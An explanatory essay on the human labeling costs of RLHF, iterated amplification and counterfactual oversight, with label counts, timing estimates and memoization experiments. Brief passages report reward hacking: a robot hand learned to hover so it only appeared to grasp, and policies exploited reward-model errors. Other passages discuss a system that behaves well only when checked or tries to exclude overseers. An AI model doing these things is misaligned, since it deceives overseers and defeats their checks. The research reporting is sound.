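Language models could still give H' a good start, because they already split many questions sensibly. In *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, split 82 database questions into 258 subquestions, and human reviewers judged 250 of them valid. A similar check in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that 103 of 120 splits by a language model were valid. But a set of valid subquestions can be incomplete. A model that never asked about wheelchair access could pass this kind of review if the questions it did ask were sensible. H's time would probably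 be best spent teaching H' about such omissions and deciding how to combine the answers.

People still split questions by hand for other purposes. For *MoNaCo* (2025), a set of difficult questions that draw on dozens of documents, annotators broke each question into simpler ones to make it easier to answer. According to the survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), developers also write fixed lists of steps, such as design, coding, review and testing for software, to use on whole classes of tasks. One list can serve for thousands of tasks and takes very little human time, but it can't adapt to what is unusual about a particular case.

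*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that having humans split tasks into subtasks is hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training a stronger AI to do the splitting. No published experiment seems to have trained an H' on a real person's decisions for a task that nobody can grade, so the number of human queries this would take is still unknown.

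## Label counts in RLHF and in human decomposition projects

Several developers have published how many human labels their RLHF projects used. The largest project below used about 1.4 million comparisons. The closest thing to amplification with real people is a 2021 OpenAI project, which used about 100,000 human labels to train a model to summarize whole novels.

### RLHF label counts from 2020 to 2023

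For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts. The posters had already written short summaries, which gave the researchers about 117,000 demonstrations for free. They then hired people to compare pairs of summaries. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, their version of GPT-3. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected comparisons every week for its chat model and trained five successive versions. Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, a dataset of step-level labels. Newer models have long since replaced these, but the counts still give a sense of scale.

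| Project | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Step-level ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | About 117,000, by Reddit users | 64,832 | None |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 13,000 | 33,000 rankings of 4 to 9 outputs | None |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | None |
| Lightman and colleagues, 2023 | None | None | 1,085,590, of which they kept about 800,000 |

The work behind each number varies a lot. The 33,000 InstructGPT rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many outputs each labeler ranked. The demonstrations were mostly short. Those for contractor-written prompts averaged 38 tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers sometimes built several training examples from one instruction. Meta's labelers had to write a prompt before comparing two responses to it, and their conversations averaged about four turns.

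Published counts can differ even for a single dataset. Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons for their Reddit data, while Meta's researchers list 176,625 for the same project, perhaps because they included comparisons meant for evaluation.

Developers also decided when they had enough labels. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 because the model's own responses were often as good as the handwritten ones, and moved its labelers to comparisons. The reward model was still getting more accurate at 1.4 million comparisons. In the Reddit project, each doubling of the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 added a little over three points.

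### Labeling since 2023

Meta continued to collect human comparisons for its Llama 3 models, gathering new ones in each of six training rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Much research on step-level ratings has moved away from human raters. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes human rating as the main approach of early studies, and as costly and hard to do consistently. A common replacement is to have a model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the correct final answer. This works only for questions with a known answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) aims to produce step-level labels without human ratings or known answers.

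Other recent work gives an idea of how few human comparisons can be useful. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on different amounts of human preference data. In one test, they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on comparisons from the Reddit project and had an AI judge compare its summaries with reference summaries.

| Human comparisons used | Share of summaries the judge preferred to the reference |
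|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 230 | 20% |
| 769 | 28% |
| 3,000 | 31% |
| 6,000 | 42% |
| 12,000 | 53% |

The first few hundred comparisons made the model worse, and it took about 6,000 to restore its original performance. The researchers suggest that a small training set damages a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data. The other two models, which could barely summarize at first, hardly improved with up to 769 comparisons but improved sharply with 10,000.

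The pattern was similar for general helpfulness with HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences from 2025. Models trained on up to 769 of its examples stayed close to their starting performance, and 10,000 examples made a large difference. The experiments used small models and one training recipe, so the thresholds may not apply to stronger models. Still, 10,000 is about the number of decisions that the overseer model H' needed for a typical 2018 puzzle.

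### Summarizing whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarize novels that average more than 100,000 words. A labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. The researchers describe their method as a form of iterated amplification in which a program, not a person, splits the task.

The program cuts a book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each, and the model summarizes each passage. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarizes each group, which leaves about 20 longer summaries. The program joins up to eight of those at a time and the model summarizes again, until there is a single summary. This takes about 224 summaries per book. The same model writes all of them, with earlier summaries from the same level as context.

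People labeled individual summaries in this tree, either by writing one themselves or by choosing the better of two written by the model. To label a summary near the top, a person read only the model's summaries from the level below, so no labeler had to read the whole book.

The researchers started with the opening passages of each book, the 10 to 13 that feed into the first higher-level summary. Once the model did well on those, they added that higher-level summary, and later they collected labels from the whole tree. They worked upward because a person can't usefully judge a summary of incoherent summaries, so labeling the higher levels early would have wasted human time.

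A model trained only on labels from the start of each book, about 6% of the tree, summarized whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree. The final large model, which had the most labels from the full tree, was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers couldn't fully explain this and didn't rule out a bug.

On a seven-point scale, labelers gave a 6 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to more than 15%. Human-written summaries also received these scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse. They often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president.

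This project saved human time because the model wrote almost all of the summaries. Splitting the task would not have saved any time by itself. A person took about 6.5 minutes to read and summarize a passage, and probably 10 to 15 minutes for each of the other summaries. Writing all 224 would take a person about 27 hours, twice as long as reading the book and summarizing it directly.

### What Ought's experiments say about counts

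Ought put people in the positions that X would fill, so it couldn't make this saving. Ten people who each spend 40 hours on the same question and make one decision per minute can make 24,000 decisions in total. If each question above the bottom level is split into five subquestions, this is enough for a tree with five levels below the top, which takes 7,811 decisions, but not for one with six, which takes 39,061.

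Ought was interested in very hard tests, such as whether people who haven't read a textbook could solve its hardest exercise if each worked only briefly. Even researchers who thought amplification might work didn't expect a small group to do this without extra tricks. From early on, Ought discussed making the trees larger by automating some of the splitting and storing answers for reuse.

An attempt of this kind might therefore fail only because ten people can't fill a big enough tree, which wouldn't show that amplification needs too many human judgments. Human experiments are better evidence on whether people can split a task at all. Wu and colleagues cited Ought's work when saying that this remained an open question for natural tasks.

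Ought later applied the idea in Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models. For example, such a system can find out whether a study was double-blind by splitting the question until a model only has to check whether one paragraph mentions a placebo. Users can mark a wrong answer with a thumbs down, so the human work per question falls from thousands of decisions to at most a quick rating. But the rating doesn't identify which step went wrong.

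### Converting labels to hours

The book project has the most detailed timings. For a single passage, reading took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took 4, and comparing two summaries took 1.5. Labelers usually read a passage once and made three comparisons, so each comparison took 1.8 minutes in practice. That is less than a third of the 6.5 minutes it took to read a passage and write a summary as a demonstration.

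Wu and colleagues tested whether quicker labels still teach the model enough, using a model of 6 billion parameters on the opening passages. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations. At the times above, the mixture takes about 690 hours to label and the demonstrations alone take about 1,080. With twice as many labels, the mixture was clearly better than demonstrations alone. So demonstrations were worth the extra time at first, but comparisons were a better use of time once the model could write decent summaries.

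The table converts the three largest sets of comparisons and demonstrations with usable figures. Only the first total comes directly from the researchers.

| Project | Labels | Time per label | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 64,832 | About 2 to 5 minutes, if the total was 2,000 to 5,000 hours | "Thousands of labeler hours" |
| Books | About 100,000 | 1.8 to 15 minutes, depending on the kind | 3,000 to 25,000 hours |
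| Llama 2 | 1,418,091 | About 2 minutes, estimated from reading time | 47,000 hours |

The Llama 2 estimate comes to about 24 years of full-time work. It assumes that labelers read two responses of average length at the same speed as the book labelers. The true figure is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the time for writing prompts.

The count of 64,832 Reddit comparisons doesn't measure how much work they took. A comparison took much longer than the few seconds people needed in the 2017 experiments. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the post, which helped them notice ambiguities. The researchers also trained the labelers, answered their questions and held video calls about difficult cases.

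### Whether labels outlast the model

A comparison can help train later models as well as the one that produced the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models in four stages, each time on all the comparisons collected so far. The first stage used about 10,800 comparisons and the last about 64,700. Just over half of the comparisons in the last stage involved only summaries written by Reddit users or the project's two earliest models.

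Labels collected before training aren't always enough, though. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers trained one summarization model with labels they gathered as it improved and another with labels on the original model's outputs only. People preferred the first model's summaries 71% of the time. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a certain style, the two approaches worked about equally well.

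Meta's researchers gathered new comparisons from the latest chat model before training each new version, because the reward model's scores can quickly become less accurate as the chat model improves and its responses come to differ from those the reward model has seen. For Llama 3, they trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization, which trains the chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

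In amplification, labels also go out of date because H reacts to X's answers, and the book project shows how large that problem might be. About 200 of the 224 summaries in a tree are summaries of passages from the book. The passages never change, so a good human summary of one is useful for every later model. The other 24 are summaries of the model's own summaries, so a label from an early round is based on worse summaries than the current model would produce.

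Wu and colleagues kept all their old labels anyway. They also found that more training on passages improved the summaries one level up, so some human work at the bottom of the tree helped higher up. A transit question would have fewer fixed inputs, though someone's opinion on how much delay riders should accept would stay useful.

### How much skill a judgment takes

RLHF labelers disagree often, even on short texts. In the Reddit project, two labelers chose the same summary 72% of the time, and two researchers agreed 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select InstructGPT's contractors, who agreed with each other at almost the same rate.

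Collecting more labels per comparison can reduce this noise. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But this tripled the number of labels, so they usually collected only one per comparison. Removing the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the reward model.

RLHF learns from many people at once, so a contractor who leaves can be replaced without starting over. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose labels they were trained on.

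It's less clear that the same would work for H, because two people may agree that one transit assessment is better than another and still ask completely different subquestions. RLHF labelers can also recognize a good output they couldn't have produced, while H has to come up with each subquestion. Writing subquestions is probably closer to writing a demonstration, which took more than three times as long as a comparison in the book project.

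### Whether amplification needs more labels than RLHF

Amplification arguably should need no more labels than RLHF. It turns one large task into many small ones, and a person can judge each about as quickly as an RLHF comparison. If labels on some of the small tasks teach the model to do the rest, the number of labels needed depends on how varied the small tasks are, and hardly at all on the size of the large one.

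The book project supports much of this. A novel in its training set was about 400 times as long as a typical Reddit post, but the project used only about one and a half times as many labels as the Reddit project, and far fewer than Llama 2. Training on labels from the opening of a book also generalized to the rest of the tree.

However, the book summaries were clearly worse than human ones, while people preferred the best Reddit model's summaries to those written by Reddit users about 65% of the time, even after correcting for length. Mistakes in the lower-level book summaries accumulated in the higher-level ones. More labels might not have fixed this, since adding labels from the full tree didn't help. The project therefore shows that a similar number of labels can produce a working system, but not that it can produce one of similar quality.

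Books are also an unusually easy case for learning from a few parts of the tree because, like the 2018 puzzles but unlike transit questions, they split into smaller versions of the same task.

The biggest difference from amplification is that nobody had to decide how to split a book. Each label covered one summary, as in ordinary RLHF, whereas amplification also requires H to choose subquestions. If H chose three subquestions and gave a final answer for each of 100,000 questions, the total time would again depend mostly on how long H has to think. At one minute per decision, the work would take about 6,700 hours, far less than the estimate for Llama 2. At one hour per question, it would take 100,000 hours, more than twice that estimate.

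Having a program split the text could also cause errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Labelers at the next level judged summaries only against the summaries below them, so they could not catch the mistake. A person able to ask another subquestion might have caught it, but that would have required one more human decision.

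## Learning from rare human evaluations

RLHF and the overseer model H' both rely on a sample of judgments that a model learns to predict. Christiano had earlier proposed a general form of this arrangement, called counterfactual oversight. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, his post on the website Arbital, an automated system flips a biased coin each time it needs human feedback. The coin has a very small chance of landing heads (0.001% in his example), in which case the system consults a person. Whichever way the coin lands, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted.

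Suppose a city lets such a system run its buses, making ten million decisions a year about holding, rerouting or canceling them. If people review 0.001% of these decisions, they review 100 a year, which takes 100 hours at an hour each. The system doesn't wait for the reviews, so a reviewer can spend an afternoon on a decision the system made in a second. A committee or even a whole electorate could do the reviewing.

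But a review can't stop a bad decision. By the time the reviewer objects to a cancellation, the passengers have already missed their bus, so the objection only improves later predictions.

Christiano gave two reasons why the probability can't fall to zero. Reviewers need some practice, though one person could get enough by overseeing thousands of machines. The system also needs data to predict the reviewer's answers, and the amount depends on what else it knows. A capable system that hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes" can work out that this person would object to dropping them, even if it has seen no examples of dropped boxes. A weaker system might have to consult people regularly, but many similar systems could share the answers.

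If the predictions are good, any remaining failure would also have happened with a person in charge. Poor predictions lead the system to make mistakes that a person would have caught.

### What random checks catch and miss

A system can do well in training and badly in use because conditions have changed, or because it learned from a coincidence in the training data. For example, if people reviewed the bus system's decisions only in summer, it might learn nothing about snow.

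Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains how random reviews avoid this. Any decision can be selected at random to become a training example, so the reviewed decisions are a random sample of all the system's decisions, including the ones it makes in snow. The system has to choose each action without knowing whether it will be reviewed, so it can't behave well only when someone is checking. If it does well on the reviewed decisions, it should do about equally well on the rest.

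Christiano thought this was more than most projects would need, and that developers could usually find something less demanding. He valued it as a method that takes fairly few resources and should keep working for very capable systems. It still requires the system to cooperate with oversight. A system trying to exclude people would have many ways to do so, however the coin landed.

The guarantee also applies only to average performance, so it does little to rule out rare disasters. Suppose one in every 10,000 of the bus system's decisions is dangerous. A single random check misses this fault with probability 0.9999, and 1,000 independent checks all miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. At Christiano's rate, those 1,000 checks are spread over 100 million decisions, of which about 10,000 are dangerous.

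Reviewers would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once, and one example may not be enough for the system to learn from. Developers could stage dangerous cases, such as a flood or a bridge closure. But checks on staged cases would not be a random sample, and the system might be able to distinguish a staged flood from a real one.

### Practicing without a score

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a system sees the reward for only a few of its episodes, or attempts at the task, but has to do well on all of them. The bus system can use the other episodes to learn how traffic responds to its decisions, and it can estimate their missing rewards with a model trained on the few known ones.

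Christiano proposed scoring such learners by N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes a learner needs to reach a given standard and F is the number for which it sees the reward. A lower score is better. Here are two imaginary learners that end up equally good:

| Learner | Episodes (N) | Labeled episodes (F) | N + 1000F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees every reward | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,010,000 |
| Sees few rewards | 1,000,000 | 500 | 1,500,000 |

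The learner that sees few rewards costs much less overall, although it needs a hundred times as much practice. The factor of 1,000 is the cost of a label divided by the cost of an episode, the same ratio used in the break-even rule. In the earlier example, where four minutes of H's time cost as much as 400 attempts by X, this learner would still cost less, with a total equal to the cost of 1.2 million episodes rather than 4 million. It would cost more if a label cost less than about 104 episodes, which could happen with AI agents whose attempts cost several dollars each.

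Developers can't always collect the labels once and reuse them. In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano considers a system that answers questions. Developers can train any number of models on answers written by people, but this training treats every answer that differs from the person's as wrong, and so pushes the model to answer as a person would. The model won't learn to admit that it doesn't know a common-sense fact, for example, because people do know it.

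People could instead rate the model's own answers, but those ratings go out of date as the model learns. To reduce the work of rating, Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the ratings, asking people about the most informative cases, and learning from unlabeled data. He also saw an advantage in having people compare answers rather than score them. As the model improves, people may want to grade it more strictly, which changes what a score of 7 means but not which of two answers is better.

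*TraPO* (2025) uses semi-supervised reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. Its models did nearly as well with 10% of the labels as with all of them. Without any labels, a model could learn to give wrong answers confidently. The labels were known correct answers, so this doesn't show that 10% would be enough when a person has to judge the answers.

### The 2017 experiment

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran the first large test of learning from rare human evaluations, on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The researchers withheld the true reward from the system and blacked out the score on the Atari screen.

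Policy training, labeling and reward model training ran at the same time. Besides choosing between two clips, labelers could call a tie or say they couldn't tell. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time. Most labelers were contractors who had only a short description of each task, though the researchers asked them to play each Atari game for five minutes first.

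| Tasks | Human comparisons per task | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 | Nearly as good on all eight |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Better on one, close on some, much worse on others |

Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers also tested labels that a program generated from the true reward. On most Atari games, human labels worked as well as the same number of generated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer generated labels. Each task had only one run with human labels, so small differences don't mean much.

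How well human labels work depends a lot on what people can see in a clip, as the games with the best and worst results show. In the driving game Enduro, a player scores by passing other cars, which a beginner rarely manages by accident. The labelers preferred any progress toward passing a car, and the policy learned more from these preferences than from the real score. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

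The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, while the robot practiced for 70 simulated hours. When the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, the resulting backflips were less elegant.

In the Atari experiments, the labels cost roughly as much as the computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of training cost about $25. Free labels would therefore have cut the total cost by only about 60%.

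### Under 1% or about 0.1%

Versions of the paper by Christiano and colleagues differ on how much of the system's behavior people judged. The full paper's abstract gives a figure of less than 1%, while the abstract on the conference website gives about 0.1%. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, also gives about 0.1%.

The paper's appendix gives the numbers needed to check the Atari figure. People compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw at most 275,000 of the policy's 50 million training steps, or 0.55%. For the backflip, they compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which is 45 minutes out of 70 hours, or about 1%.

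"Less than 1%" is therefore closer to what people watched. The 0.1% figure is probably a rounded estimate. It matches the conclusion of the conference paper, where Christiano and colleagues write that a reward model can reduce the interaction needed by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or a factor of about a thousand. Someone who used the 0.1% figure to plan a budget would allow for only about a fifth of the human viewing that the Atari runs needed.

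### Why old labels stop working

The 2017 researchers also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it hit the ball back and forth forever. Leike and colleagues explain that if the reward model overestimates the reward in situations that nobody has judged, the policy learns to seek out those situations.

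In the main experiments, people therefore kept labeling throughout training, but less often as it went on. The number of queries they answered per step fell by about half each time the total number of training steps doubled. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels had enough influence.

The general problem is called reward-model overoptimization. Suppose that, among the transit assessments people have compared, the longer ones are usually better. A reward model may then learn to reward length itself. X's assessments get longer and better at first, but later they get longer without improving, and the reward model keeps raising their scores.

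Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human and called its scores gold scores. The large model labeled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these, then optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores.

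They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed these formulas:

- For best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, R = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

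Here α describes how quickly optimization improves the answers at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors lower the gold score as d grows. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would rise to 1.25 at d = 2.5 and fall back to zero at d = 5. The smaller reward model's score would keep rising, so developers who watched only that score would see no problem.

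More labels made the reward models harder to exploit, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but going over the same ones four times didn't help at all. The 2017 robot tasks needed only 700 comparisons, presumably because it is much easier to judge whether a robot is moving to the right than whether an answer is good.

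Gao and colleagues also worked out what fresh labels should achieve. Suppose developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on new labels before each one. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which gives a total of

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refreshing the labels over k rounds therefore adds βd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.69βd. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed across rounds. The researchers didn't test it and expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

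### How often people have to label again

Developers gain little by collecting far more labels at the start to avoid refreshing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains why by treating training as picking the best of many responses whose quality varies at random. Ranking 100 responses by comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, and the best response is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Ranking 10,000 takes about 50 million comparisons, and the best is on average only about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

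In their model, the possible improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Ten times as many labels therefore raise the useful divergence by only about 2.3. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people, the peak improvement fitted the square root of log M closely, though log M fitted almost as well. The theory assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't cover labels on outputs that the model learns to produce later. Those labels could be more useful.

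Wolf and colleagues tested fresh labels directly, with a small language model and another simulated human. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences for 1,000 instructions, using responses from the latest policy. Heavy optimization pushed the gold score below zero after one round of labels, but the score stayed positive after four. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

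Each round added fresher labels, but the improvement didn't come just from having more of them, because a reward model trained on only the latest round's labels also did much better than the first one. Training on all the labels so far worked best. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round also helped, because a policy that had already learned to exploit a reward model often failed to recover.

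*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chat models in commercial use. Each time the developers added a batch of human preferences, the reward model got better at predicting that batch. Its predictions on earlier batches didn't improve much, but they didn't get worse either, so the old labels were still worth keeping.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several schedules for collecting preference labels. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters, using a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate human choices. One version collected all its labels before training. Another retrained after every 25,600 comparisons (400 batches of 64). A third updated both the reward model and the policy after every batch. The two versions that collected new labels during training did much better than the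 one that collected them all beforehand.

When the researchers also chose comparisons by how informative they were likely to be, fewer than 20,000 labels worked as well as 200,000 collected in advance. This tenfold reduction comes from combining fresh labels with better-chosen comparisons. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

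Updating after every batch is easy when a program supplies the labels, but when people supply them, training has to wait. Twenty thousand comparisons make about 312 batches of 64. With 64 people working at once, the waits would total about ten hours if each comparison took two minutes, or 13 days of nonstop work if each took an hour, as a transit question might. For slow judgments, it is probably better to update a few times with larger batches, especially since Wolf and colleagues got most of the benefit from three rounds.

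Two other papers look at whether developers can update a reward model without collecting new human judgments. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and Ishida (2025) retrain it on the old comparisons but give more weight to responses like those the current model writes. This did significantly better than standard RLHF on summarization and chatbot data. It presumably helps less once the model writes responses unlike any in the old data.

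Letting the judge label its own new training data doesn't seem to work. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studies image models that score their own output. As training changed the images, a fixed judge's agreement with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then updated the judge between rounds on new images it had labeled itself. Agreement recovered to only 0.50 after the first update and was down to 0.19 after the fourth. H' would probably have the same problem if developers updated it on its own decisions instead of H's.

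Fresh human labels don't help if people keep making the same mistake. In one of OpenAI's 2017 tests, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons from the same camera would have rewarded the same trick. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

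Catching a misleading transit assessment would take a more careful reader, and H has time to read carefully when evaluations are rare. But careful reviews use up the budget quickly. If H spends an eight-hour day on each assessment at $60 an hour, and an attempt by X costs one cent, H can afford to review one attempt in 48,000. In ten million attempts, H would do about 208 reviews, a tenth of the number of comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed before they were much better than chance.

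## Reusing answers to subquestions

Amplification needs fewer human judgments if each one helps answer more than one question. Memoization means storing the answer to a question and returning it when the same question comes up again. Programmers use it to avoid repeating calculations, and in amplification it can also avoid repeating human work.

In Christiano and colleagues' outline for answering the transit question, H looks for comparable projects when estimating construction costs, and again when estimating maintenance costs. In a tree, these are separate branches, each with its own subquestions. With memoization, the system stores the answer from the first branch and reuses it in the second. The tree becomes a graph in which several questions can share a subquestion, and the system answers each distinct question only once.

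### Counting the repeats in a puzzle

In the 2018 puzzle about repeated shuffles, H might be asked where an item is after 32 applications of a shuffle. H splits this into two questions, asking where the item is after the first 16 applications and where 16 more would take it from there. H splits each of those into two questions about 8 applications, and so on down to single applications, which the system looks up. One question about 32 applications therefore takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 splits.

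Suppose H wants these answers for all 64 items.

| Applications | Splits per item without storage | Splits for 64 items without storage | Splits for 64 items with storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 3 | 192 | 64 |
| 8 | 7 | 448 | 64 |
| 16 | 15 | 960 | 64 |
| 32 | 31 | 1,984 | 64 |
| Total | 57 | 3,648 | 320 |

H makes three decisions for each split, choosing two subquestions and giving a final answer. At one minute per decision, reusing stored answers cuts H's work from 182 hours to 16.

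Memoization helps only when different questions lead to the same subquestions, so most of the saving comes from asking about every item. A single question about 32 applications of the shuffle takes 31 splits with or without it, unless the shuffle returns the item to a place it has already been.

The stored answers are also useless for any other shuffle. For each instance of the puzzle, the 2018 system randomly drew one of the roughly 10⁸⁹ ways to shuffle 64 items, so H would have had to start again each time.

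### Exact matches, patterns and trained models

H makes all 320 splits the same way, by asking where the item is after half the applications and then asking the same question starting from that position. A system that matches only exact questions can't take advantage of this. If it recognized the pattern, H would need to demonstrate it only once, in three decisions. An odd number of applications needs one extra lookup, so demonstrating that version would take four decisions. Those seven decisions, plus a few for halving numbers and telling odd from even, would cover every question about every shuffle.

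A trained model can generalize without anyone specifying the pattern. H' learned this rule from 7,000 queries, presumably needing so many because a single example doesn't show which of its parts can vary. But those queries cover only about 2,000 questions, and one shuffle has 3,968 possible questions. H's answers were too few to fill a table for a single shuffle, yet the system learned to handle new ones.

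Distillation also generalizes, but from answers instead of decisions. It resembles dynamic programming, which solves each small problem once and stores the result in a table for use in larger ones. Christiano and colleagues compare their method to Expert Iteration, the kind of training behind AlphaGo Zero, and describe such methods as dynamic programming "where neural networks replace lookup tables". A real table for every shuffle would need more than 10⁹² entries, so X has to learn what the entries have in common. The work of going through a tree is then spread over all the later questions that X answers without one.

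The drawback is that X answers every question, whether or not its training covered anything similar. With a table, the system can send a question to H if the table has no entry for it.

In a 2018 talk, Ought proposed using all of these in sequence, first memoizing H, then training a model to imitate H in situations with no stored match, and eventually distilling. The imitating model would have to abstain when unsure, because even a low rate of bad guesses could cascade through a series of decisions. Imitation alone wouldn't be enough, because if the number of decisions grows exponentially, automating 90% of them still leaves too many. In a tree where each person asks five subquestions, every extra level multiplies the work by about five, so a tenfold reduction offsets fewer than two more levels. Distillation avoids this by replacing whole branches, however deep they are. A stored answer also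 replaces a whole branch, but only when the same question recurs.

### Ought's automation

Ought built software that stored H's individual decisions. The software used recursive workspaces, each showing one person a question, the subquestions asked so far and their answers. Each subquestion opened a new workspace, which could go to someone else. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, memoizing H means saving H's response to each workspace and checking for a saved response before asking a person.

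If workspaces show every detail, few of them will match. Ought dealt with this using pointers, which are labels for pieces of data that H can open or leave closed. For example, H might see the question "What is 300 × 5019?" as "What is #1 × #2?" If H acts without opening the pointers, the numbers behind them can't have affected the decision, so the system can reuse that decision for any other numbers.

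The taxonomy gives the example of finding the length of a list. H asks whether the list is empty. If it isn't, H asks for the list without its first entry, asks for the length of that shorter list, asks for one plus that length, and replies with the result. If the list is empty, H replies with 0. These are six different decisions. Without reuse, H would make five decisions for each entry and two for the empty list at the end, which is 5,002 decisions for a list of 1,000 entries. Once the six are stored, the system can find the length of any list without H, as long as it can also do the small steps, such as adding one.

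Ought implemented this in *Patchwork*, a command-line program. H can ask a subquestion, open a pointer, write notes or reply, and the program repeats H's action whenever the same context recurs. This assumes that H is a pure function, meaning H always does the same thing in the same context.

Ought took the idea further with Affable, a successor to Patchwork written by Derek Elkins. Elkins used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation using only functions. Elkins worked through two examples by answering questions:

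- `(λx.x)(λy.y)`, which gives an input to a function that returns whatever it receives.
- `(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)`, which gives two inputs to a function that returns the first.

After that, Affable could evaluate every other expression without human help, including exponentiation and programs that run forever. Elkins confirmed this by reading the stored decisions as computer code.

Two examples were probably enough because the lambda calculus has only three kinds of expression, and the examples cover every case the evaluation procedure has to distinguish. Elkins also knew the procedure in advance and was in effect writing a program one answer at a time. So when a complete procedure exists, the number of human decisions can depend on the procedure's length rather than on how many questions it later answers, but nobody has a complete procedure for deciding how much delay riders should put up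 with.

Ought (2018) planned to delay extensive experiments until it had a web app with this kind of automation. The app it then used for experiments with people lacked the automation, so those experiments couldn't measure how often stored decisions would have saved someone work.

### Saving human time and saving computing time

Some kinds of reuse save only computing time. In the 2018 experiments, X first processed the context, such as the full description of a shuffle, into an encoding, which it then used to answer questions. Processing the context took most of the computation, so the researchers asked many questions about each context and reused one encoding for all of them, including the subquestions. This made training about ten times faster, but it didn't reduce the number of decisions H had to make.

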